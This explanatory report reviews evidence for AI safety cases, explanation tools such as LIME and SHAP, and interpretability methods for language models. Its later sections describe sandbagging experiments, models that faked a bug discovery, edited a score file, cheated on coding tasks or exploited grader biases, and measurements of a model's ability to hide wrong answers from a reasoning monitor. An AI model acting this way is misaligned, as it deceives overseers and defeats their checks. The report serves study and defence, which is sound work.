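Finally, the developer has to keep the safeguards in place. As evidence that it will, the paper cites the developer's own commitments and the view that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. This overlooks the developer's incentives to loosen the safeguards. In SecureBio's BioTIER test, two models became less likely to refuse dangerous requests over three months, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their written commitments without a clear explanation.

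### The objection from safety engineering

Safety engineers have used safety cases since the British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and some of them think AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and maintain it until they retire the system. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence.

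Much of this criticism concerns earlier work, including a 2024 framework by Clymer and others. The misuse example handles the period after release better, since the developer keeps testing and has to respond to what it finds. But it still starts with a dangerous model and covers only whether the safeguards around it are good enough. It leaves out whether the developer should have removed dangerous material from the training data, which would have been much easier to do before training.

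Feakins and colleagues also want developers to eliminate a hazard if they can, reduce it if they can't, and record any remaining risk so that a named person or organisation is responsible for accepting it. In the UK, that decision follows the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop making improvements only when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

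ALARP can require more than a fixed threshold does. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could pay $5 million a year for an extra check that prevents $20 million of expected harm. Its release adds only $50 million of expected harm, so it meets the $75 million limit without the check. ALARP would still require the check, because it costs less than the harm it prevents. The developer would also have less reason to argue about whether the expected harm is really $50 million or $100 million, since the check would be worth buying either way.

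A poorly made safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made. When a release depends on choosing 0.15% rather than 0.2%, a developer that wants to release the model can choose the lower figure, and nobody can prove it wrong. Feakins and colleagues see the same worry in a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases.

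The engineering approach also has limits. An aircraft designer can calculate how much load a wing will bear, but an AI developer often cannot predict what a model will be able to do before training and testing it. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work for general-purpose AI, which also lacks the established standards that other industries use to derive their safety requirements. A record of careful decisions during training would make a case more convincing, but the developer would still need the red-team results.

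### GovAI's safeguard levels

A regulator or customer who doubts the dollar figures could ask for evidence that is easier to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the GovAI report, makes seven recommendations:

1. Report results on shared tests, broken down by category of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests.
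2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. State how the requirements become stricter as the model gives more help with biological tasks, even within one capability tier.
5. Explain how new findings lead to a fresh assessment and to changes in the safeguards.
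6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other forms of oversight when those researchers get a model with fewer restrictions.

Developers can already collect the information that most of these require, so they could follow them without estimating how many people want to make a biological weapon. The fourth would also prevent a developer from applying the same safeguards to a model that has just crossed a threshold and to one far beyond it.

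The GovAI report also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine results for the different safeguards into a single rating. A reviewer could then check whether a model's level is high enough against a particular kind of attacker. This is more realistic than a calculation that depends on hundredths of a percentage point, because a reviewer may be able to tell strong safeguards from weak ones without knowing the exact risk.

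The levels are only an outline so far, and a lot depends on how evaluators combine the results. If they average them, excellent filters could hide that a company needs weeks to repair a jailbreak. If the weakest part determines the level, one poor account check could keep it low despite good work everywhere else. Someone also has to decide which level is enough for each model, which again means deciding how much risk to accept.

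### Safety cases before training continues

Some decisions have to be made before release, as OpenAI learned when agents it was testing internally attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 the company put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence about the models' behaviour before starting the run.

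On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making this a general rule. Under the proposal, developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

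The guidelines cover training only, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They ask developers to attack their own sandboxes with the models they are training, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and monitor training runs as they happen. They also ask developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to decide what level of recognition would block further work. This recognition matters for the misuse example too, which assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does for customers.

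IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's proposed principles, several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any of them could veto the run. The reviewers would include the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers who run the training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

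All the reviewers named in that report work for the company that wants to train the model. Clymer and colleagues would not let a tester own shares in the developer. The people with a veto should arguably meet a similar standard, or at least share the decision with someone who does. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out.

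By November the company was describing safety cases as part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also reported that it can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. An outsider could check that claim with an unannounced drill, which would be better evidence than a written promise.

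On 1 December, OpenAI went further and proposed that all companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. It did not say who would enforce this. It also suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from internal code.

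### What an outside assessor needs to see

Each claim in a safety case calls for different evidence. For the misuse example, an assessor would need at least the following:

| Claim | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| The harmful requests are representative | The full list, and the reasons for any safer substitutes |
| The tests used the same safeguards that customers will get | Both versions, and the settings for each platform |
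| The red team was strong enough | Testers' skills, pay and hours, and records of failed attempts |
| The estimates of attempts and harm are cautious | Each expert's figures and reasons, as well as the average |
| The developer can respond in time | Records of past repairs and the results of drills |

Outside assessors often get much less than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that companies usually let them send requests and read the answers, but not examine the model's internals. They also get limited technical information, and days rather than weeks to do the work. The UK institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the case Clymer and colleagues describe, red-teamers search for months.

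Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to the EU code of practice's requirement that access be "appropriate". At the lowest level, assessors can only query the model and receive minimal information, which may be enough for a minor update. At the middle level, they receive substantial information and limited access to the model's internals, which may suit a model much more capable than the last one. At the highest level, they can examine all the internals, retrain the model and see comprehensive information about it. This may be appropriate when, for example, the release decision depends on the evaluation, as it would with a safety case.

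For a case about misuse of a hosted model, an assessor probably needs information and time more than access to the model's internals. Customers can only send requests, so an assessor with the same access could test the most important claims if given several weeks and a version without safeguards for comparison. Access to the internals would still help, because the assessor could attack the model more effectively and so estimate the strength of the safeguards more cautiously.

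More access also creates risks. An assessor with an unprotected model could misuse it, and someone who works for several companies could pass on trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and supervised reading rooms. But setting up these measures takes staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

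The public will always see less than an assessor, since publishing harmful requests or successful jailbreaks would help attackers. Developers can still explain what they tested, how they tested it and how the results affected their decision. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to produce STREAM, a standard for reporting this information, initially for chemical and biological tests.

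*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of four developers' claims about biological misuse, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, so a reader could not tell whether the company had kept a good argument private or had none.

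## Explanation tools for models that score people

A tester can find out how often a content filter fails without knowing how it works. But when a bank uses a model to turn down a loan application, the applicant will ask why, and some laws entitle them to an answer. Hospitals and employers face similar questions when they use models to rank patients or job candidates. These models usually take a list of facts about a person, called features, and return a single score. They are much smaller than the models behind chatbots, which should make them easier to explain.

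LIME and SHAP are the tools most often proposed for explaining models that score people. Both are feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to one output. Both can work without access to the model's internals, by changing the inputs and recording how the score changes.

### LIME: a simple model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME explains one decision by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near that case. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, gets the complex model's score for each, and counts the copies closest to the original more heavily. It then looks for a short weighted sum of features that roughly reproduces those scores, and the weights in that sum are the explanation.

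In symbols, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*)

where *f* is the complex model, *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* near case *x*, *π*ₓ defines what counts as near, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. The method is fast. With 5,000 altered copies, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a decision by a model made of 1,000 decision trees.

One of the paper's examples shows how such a tool can reveal a problem that ordinary testing misses. A classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism was right 94% of the time on posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same pattern,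 so the classifier could score well on them while relying on irrelevant words.

LIME has limits that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. If the complex model's score curves sharply even close to the case, no weighted sum will describe it well. The program can estimate how well its sum fits, so a user can discard a poor explanation. Someone also has to decide which cases count as near, and a different choice can produce different weights.

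### SHAP: sharing out a prediction

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average prediction for a reference group, then adds the person's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change can depend on which features came first, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The result for feature *i* is its Shapley value:

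*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *F* is the full set of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only attribution of its type with three attractive properties. The shares add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the starting average. A missing feature gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, its share never falls.

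An exact calculation needs a prediction for every possible set of features, over a million for 20 features, so most programs estimate the values. Many also assume that features are independent, although some, such as income and debt, tend to be related. These programs may run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

### The same applicant with two main reasons

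Suppose a model estimates loan applicants' risk of default from their income and debt, and its estimate for one woman is 0.70. The table shows explanations of that prediction relative to two reference groups. All the numbers are invented.

| Features known | Prediction, group A | Prediction, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Income only | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Debt only | 0.40 | 0.45 |
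| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Income's Shapley value** | **0.20** | **0.25** |
| **Debt's Shapley value** | **0.30** | **0.05** |

With group A, income raises the prediction by 0.10 if it comes first (from 0.20 to 0.30) and by 0.30 if it comes after debt (from 0.40 to 0.70), for an average of 0.20. Debt adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after income, for an average of 0.30. The two shares add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.20 and 0.70.

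With group B, income adds 0.25 and debt adds 0.05, in either order. Most people in group B might have debts like hers, so learning her debt would add little to what the bank had already assumed.

The bank would name debt as the main reason if it compared her with group A and income if it compared her with group B, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Both calculations are correct, because each explains why she seems riskier than the people in that particular group. An applicant who is given one of these reasons rarely knows which group the bank used.

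A bank may have a lot of freedom in choosing which group to compare an applicant with. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes the official notes to the US rules on explaining credit refusals. One sample method in the notes compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, but the notes allow various methods. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning a feature could look for a comparison group that makes the feature's share of the explanation small.

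### When the tools disagree

The reasons can also depend on which tool the bank uses. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one tool on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving the same loan in another.

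The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants using seven features each. A program called COMPAS had rated the defendants' risk of reoffending. On a neural network trained with this data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for at least some defendants.

The tools generally disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants, possibly because there were 20 features to rank instead of seven. They also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, an older and simpler kind of model, so they may be least consistent on the models that most need explaining. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP ranked blocks of pixels in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

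LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME describes how the model treats cases similar to one person's, while SHAP compares that person with a group. But a bank has to give the applicant one set of reasons. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they settled such disagreements, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or some form of "I don't know". The survey had only 24 or 25 participants (the paper gives both numbers), and about half were academics.

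*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a 2023 paper, proposes training models so that the tools agree more often. A bank would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but the agreement would not show that the explanations were correct, because two tools can agree on a wrong answer. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that a developer can build a model to mislead LIME and SHAP, so an explanation is weaker evidence when it comes from someone with a reason to hide how the model works.

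### Breaking the model to test the explanation

Even if nobody knows the right explanation, a tester can still look for wrong ones by erasing everything the model has learned. If an explanation stays the same afterwards, it cannot explain what the model had learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. Such maps are one way to explain a model that reads medical scans. In the first test, the researchers replaced the model's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. In the second, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels. It memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images.

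Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. In the first test, their maps hardly changed even after the researchers randomised the whole network. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. A doctor might find a map convincing because it neatly outlines an organ, even though any picture of the organ would have produced the same outline. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed.

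Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In maps made with a method called Integrated Gradients, a person could still make out the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised much of the network. But the randomising had changed which pixels the map showed as counting for or against the answer. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that looking at the maps is a poor way to judge them.

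Later work has made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object and only one of them determined the correct label. Researchers still use the original test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image model. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong pixels.

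### What an attribution says about changing the outcome

The woman who learns that debt added only 0.05 to her risk cannot conclude from this that there is no point in paying it off. Suppose the model would put her risk at 0.35 if she had no debt. If almost everyone in group B has debts like hers, the calculation rarely includes anyone without debt, so this large effect barely shows up in her Shapley value.

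In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that the problem applies generally to methods that are "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference average. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each share depends only on its own feature.

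Imagine someone who sees only the attribution and has to say whether more debt would raise or lower an applicant's score. Call the chance of correctly answering "raise" the sensitivity, and the chance of correctly answering "lower" the specificity. A person who flips a coin gets 50% for each, and a person who always answers "raise" gets 100% and 0%. Guessing therefore always gives a total of 100%. The theorem states that

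specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so if the person's rule has to work for every model of the kind in question, it can do no better than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that respond to debt in opposite ways for people similar to this applicant. It then adjusts how each model scores people very different from her until her attribution is the same under both. This is possible because the attribution depends on the reference group as well as on her. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model produced it.

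The theorem applies to neural networks and other families of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, but not to linear models, which most attribution methods explain correctly. It is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still work well on the models that people actually train. The researchers show that the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models in one family of very simple curves.

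They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each, they trained ten neural networks and checked the attributions for 20 examples against what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and some simpler methods did much better on some of the tables but failed on others, and there was no way to know in advance which would happen. Only one of the tables was about people's credit. The others covered subjects such as wine, chess and shellfish, so the experiments are better evidence about neural networks in general than about lending.

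Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. Values near zero are not enough to support that conclusion, although the theorem does not show that the study was wrong.

A more reliable method is to change the input and run the model again. The bank can enter the woman's application with $5,000 less debt and tell her the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases where small changes to ten features matter, with no false alarms, provided the score cannot jump too suddenly. At a millisecond per run, that would take 20 seconds. But the number of runs needed rises very quickly as more features change together. The bank also has to choose realistic changes, since a person who pays off a loan may also have less in savings.

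*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even on very simple functions if just one group of features is correlated. It suggests giving the whole group a single attribution. A bank might then tell an applicant that her employment history counted against her, without separating the effects of her job title, salary and years of service. This explanation is less specific, but it avoids a division the method cannot make reliably.

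### Commercial tools on lending data

Lenders often buy explanation software instead of writing their own. FinRegLab, a US non-profit, worked with Stanford researchers to test products from seven companies, along with free tools. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companies applied their tools to the same four models: a logistic regression, a set of decision trees, a small neural network and a large one with hundreds of features. The researchers trained the models on credit records from a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017.

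The project covered three jobs lenders must do: giving reasons for refusals, looking for unequal effects on different groups, and checking how a model behaves when the economy changes. The researchers judged whether each tool found features related to the model's decisions, whether different tools found the same features, and whether the information was useful for the job.

Some tools found relevant information for each task, but no tool was best at everything. These results are more encouraging than Bilodeau and colleagues', partly because the tasks were easier. A tool can correctly identify debt as a factor in a decision without showing what would happen if the applicant had less of it. A lender still has to test a tool on its own model and for its own purpose, because a tool that works well for refusal letters may not work well for checking discrimination.

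In a shorter paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations help lenders make a model fairer. The companies listed the ten features that contributed most to differences between groups, and two of the proposals for improving the models were to drop the worst of these features. The new models were not significantly fairer and were often much less accurate. The remaining features probably carried much of the same information. An inspector could repair the earlier hospital formula by correcting one weight, but there is no such simple repair for a credit model with hundreds of overlapping features.

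Programs that searched automatically for models that were both accurate and fair did much better. They measured the unequal outcomes directly and did not require anyone to identify which features caused them. The evidence is limited, since only two proposals relied on dropping features and the researchers had built one of the automatic programs. It still counts against the assumption that a lender who can explain an unfair model can fix it.

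More recent work has not fixed these tools' weaknesses. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading explanations among the limitations of current techniques. None of the studies of sanity checks, disagreement, impossibility or lending used a hiring model, so an employer who buys one of these tools has to rely on evidence from other fields.

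### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, she calls LIME and SHAP untrustworthy and argues that they are unnecessary when a readable model is just as accurate. She wants regulation to favor readable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives.

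Her main example is 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk that a critically ill patient will have a seizure. Neurologists look for certain signs in a recording of the patient's brain activity, add up the points assigned to each sign, and look up the risk for that total in a table. This scoring system is both the model and its explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does.

A readable model also avoids the problem with reference groups. Suppose a scorecard adds 0.01 to an applicant's risk for every $1,000 of debt, and she owes $30,000. Her Shapley value for debt is 0.10 if the reference group owes $20,000 on average, but 0.02 if it owes $28,000. Anyone who can see the scorecard needs neither value to work out that paying off $10,000 would lower her risk by 0.10.

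For tables of facts about people, Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, but she accepts it for images, speech and language. Whether someone will repay a loan depends partly on events that no table records, such as a future illness, so a complex model may predict little better than a simple one that captures the main patterns. She also cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it, because the organisers did not think a readable one could be accurate. According to Rudin, newer methods have since produced models for the same data that fit on an index card and are as accurate as deep learning.

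She is making these claims about her own field, and her laboratory developed 2HELPS2B. She says it is as accurate as any opaque model that anyone could build from the same data, but a comparison with existing models cannot establish that.

In the lending project, by contrast, Blattner and colleagues (2022) found that the more complex models generally did better than the simpler ones, both at predicting default and at limiting differences between groups. If that holds elsewhere, a bank that switched to a readable model could refuse more people who would have repaid and treat some groups worse.

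However, the project was not a fair test of Rudin's proposal. The researchers' simple model was a logistic regression, whereas she has in mind newer methods that search for the best short scorecard. The data provider had also hidden the descriptions of some features, so the model builders could not fully use their knowledge of credit to select and combine them. This probably hurts simple models most, because complex ones can find useful combinations on their own.

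The loss of accuracy is likely to vary from one task to another, so an organisation should measure it on its own data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a way to do this in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*. According to the ICO, some banks and insurers train a readable model and an opaque "challenger" model on the same data, then use the readable one for decisions about customers and the challenger for comparison. If the readable model gets 1,000 more decisions wrong in 100,000 applications, the bank can judge whether being able to read the model justifies those extra mistakes.

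The ICO guidance recommends readable models for social and demographic data, where discrimination is a particular concern. It lists 11 types of model as broadly interpretable, including linear regression and decision trees, but notes that some become hard to read with many inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly argue that nobody could use the weights in a weighted sum with hundreds of important features to understand a decision, even if all the weights were public.

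People can also misuse a model they can read. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made participants worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. People can inspect a short scorecard, but someone still has to check its predictions against actual outcomes.

Rudin's alternative is most convincing for credit, bail and many medical scores, where the inputs already fit in a spreadsheet. She also describes image classifiers that show their reasoning, such as one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples of each species. But she counts language generation among the tasks that benefit from very complex models, so a chatbot developer cannot simply replace its model with a very simple one.

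## Explanation tools for language models

A chatbot developer cannot replace its model with a scorecard, so researchers try to work out what the model is doing. They probe its activations, read its chain of thought, and use mechanistic interpretability to break its computation into parts.

Much of this work aims to find flaws that ordinary tests miss. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Its answers would look like those of a less capable model, so the developer might release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

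### Activation probes

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, then updates the list in a series of steps called layers. An activation probe takes the list at one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*))

Here the *h*s are the internal signals, the *w*s are the weights, and *b* is a constant. Suppose there are only two signals, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and *b* is −0.6. The total is 0.5, and the probe gives a probability of about 62%.

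Researchers collect examples with and without the property they want to detect, such as deceptive and honest answers, and choose the weights that best separate the two sets. A real probe may have thousands of weights but still runs almost instantly, so Anthropic could use one as the first stage of its filters.

The UK AI Security Institute tested probes on models that it had told to underperform. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while a monitor that read only the models' answers and reasoning became less accurate as the tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task with outside tools, both methods lost accuracy. The institute suggests that monitors confuse deliberate failures with honest mistakes, which models make more often on difficult tasks. Because the institute changed both the model and the kind of task, the result does not show which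 change caused the decline.

Real attackers and flaws may be harder to spot than a model following an instruction. To test this, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. The team could also give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the other team.

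The second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly accusing all three harmless models of underperforming. A probe for deception correctly identified one underperformer on many tasks, which was better than the team managed by reading transcripts. But the odd habits also set off the probes, and the team had trouble deciding what score was normal. It relied too much on the transcripts instead.

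The team then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. When shown one correct answer to a test question, both underperforming models returned to full performance, and the team identified the one it had missed. Some harmless models also improved, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate an error rate for any of the methods because they had only one detecting team and ten models, including those from an easier trial game.

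Retraining may be more useful to developers than the probes. A developer can retrain every model this way before testing it for dangerous skills, without knowing which models are performing below their ability. Retraining may not work as well on a model that developed this behaviour on its own, since a password is an unusually simple trigger.

### Taking the computation apart

A probe detects only the property its makers chose. To find something unexpected, researchers need a way to list what the model is representing, and this is difficult because a single internal number rarely stands for one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a program that rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large dictionary:

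*h* ≈ *ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of signals, and each *f* is zero or a positive number that gives the strength of that pattern. In a standard version, the program learns the patterns by minimising

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first part penalises differences between the original signals and the rebuilt ones, and the second penalises the use of many features. A larger *λ* gives a simpler description that leaves more out. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest, or ask another AI system to do it. An explanation can therefore be wrong because the program left out something important or because a feature has the wrong name.

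Circuit tracing also estimates how features affect one another. If someone asks a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a diagram of the computation might show a feature for webs strengthening one for spiders, which strengthens one for the number eight. The diagram covers only that prompt, and its links come from straight-line estimates of the model's behaviour near the prompt, a simplification similar to the one that limits LIME.

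Researchers can test whether explanation tools help an auditor by planting a flaw in a model and comparing searches with and without the tools. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator questions a model using whichever tools the researchers allow, then guesses its hidden behaviour. Interpretability tools helped with models that had learned their behaviour from artificial documents, but those models were the easiest to audit, and most of the other tools helped with them too. The results are therefore weak evidence that interpretability tools find flaws that simpler methods would miss.

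Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the sandbagging game was over, and the result was similarly disappointing. The method showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have let the detecting team win, even though by then they knew which models were underperforming.

A newer tool has produced more striking examples. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into a list of words that the state tends to make it say, now or later. They first measure how a small change in the signals at one layer affects the model's final state. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*, for that layer. The readout for a state *h* is then

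softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

where *W* is the model's own table for turning its final state into a score for each token, norm rescales the result, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging matters because it separates what a state generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to do in one prompt.

The team applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" before the model had written any word suggesting deception. In another, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system being scored, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

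The researchers also tried the lens on two models with planted flaws. One favoured answers that exploited supposed biases in the programs that had graded it during training, and hid this from users. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the question was a simple multiplication. Neither word appeared when the lens was used on a comparison model without the flaw, or when an older kind of lens was used on the flawed model. However, the researchers knew what to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice those words among more ordinary ones such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

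The second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the lens showed words such as "fraud" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing the cheating, before the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat. The words may therefore partly reflect what the model had read. The lens also revealed nothing on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation could have missed the flaw.

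These examples show what the lens can find, but not how often it would be wrong on an unfamiliar model. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot make sense of some readouts and have not systematically measured how common these are. The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and well-practised behaviour may bypass the part of the computation it reads. The researchers therefore do not claim that the lens is enough on its own to monitor a model.

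### Reading the chain of thought

Chain of thought is the easiest of these tools to use because people can read it directly. Researchers often test its faithfulness by adding something to a prompt that might influence the answer, such as a hint, and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answers, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this kind, in which a second model reads the reasoning and judges whether the added material had an effect. In one set of health questions, named for a patient's opinion, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In this set, the private reasoning was therefore not always more candid than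 the final answers.

Across the whole set of tests, Astra's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less of it and sometimes none. When the two models wrote similar amounts, most of the difference disappeared, though not in every test. Astra also described some of its cheating in milder terms. On impossible coding tasks, it tended to present a trick for passing the tests as a normal way of organising code, while Sol more often wrote explicitly that it was getting around a restriction.

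OpenAI and the UK institute also measured abilities that could help a model evade a monitor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in the UK institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
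| Deliberate wrong answers that a reasoning monitor caught after the model was told to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The instructions in the first two rows included alternating capital and lowercase letters. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The lengths in the third row are the time a person would need. If a model can do work that would take a person half an hour without writing anything down, a monitor that reads its reasoning has much less to examine.

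The UK institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate its score. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and found a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is also rough, because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but the similar figure makes it less likely that the maths result is due only to Astra having seen the questions before.

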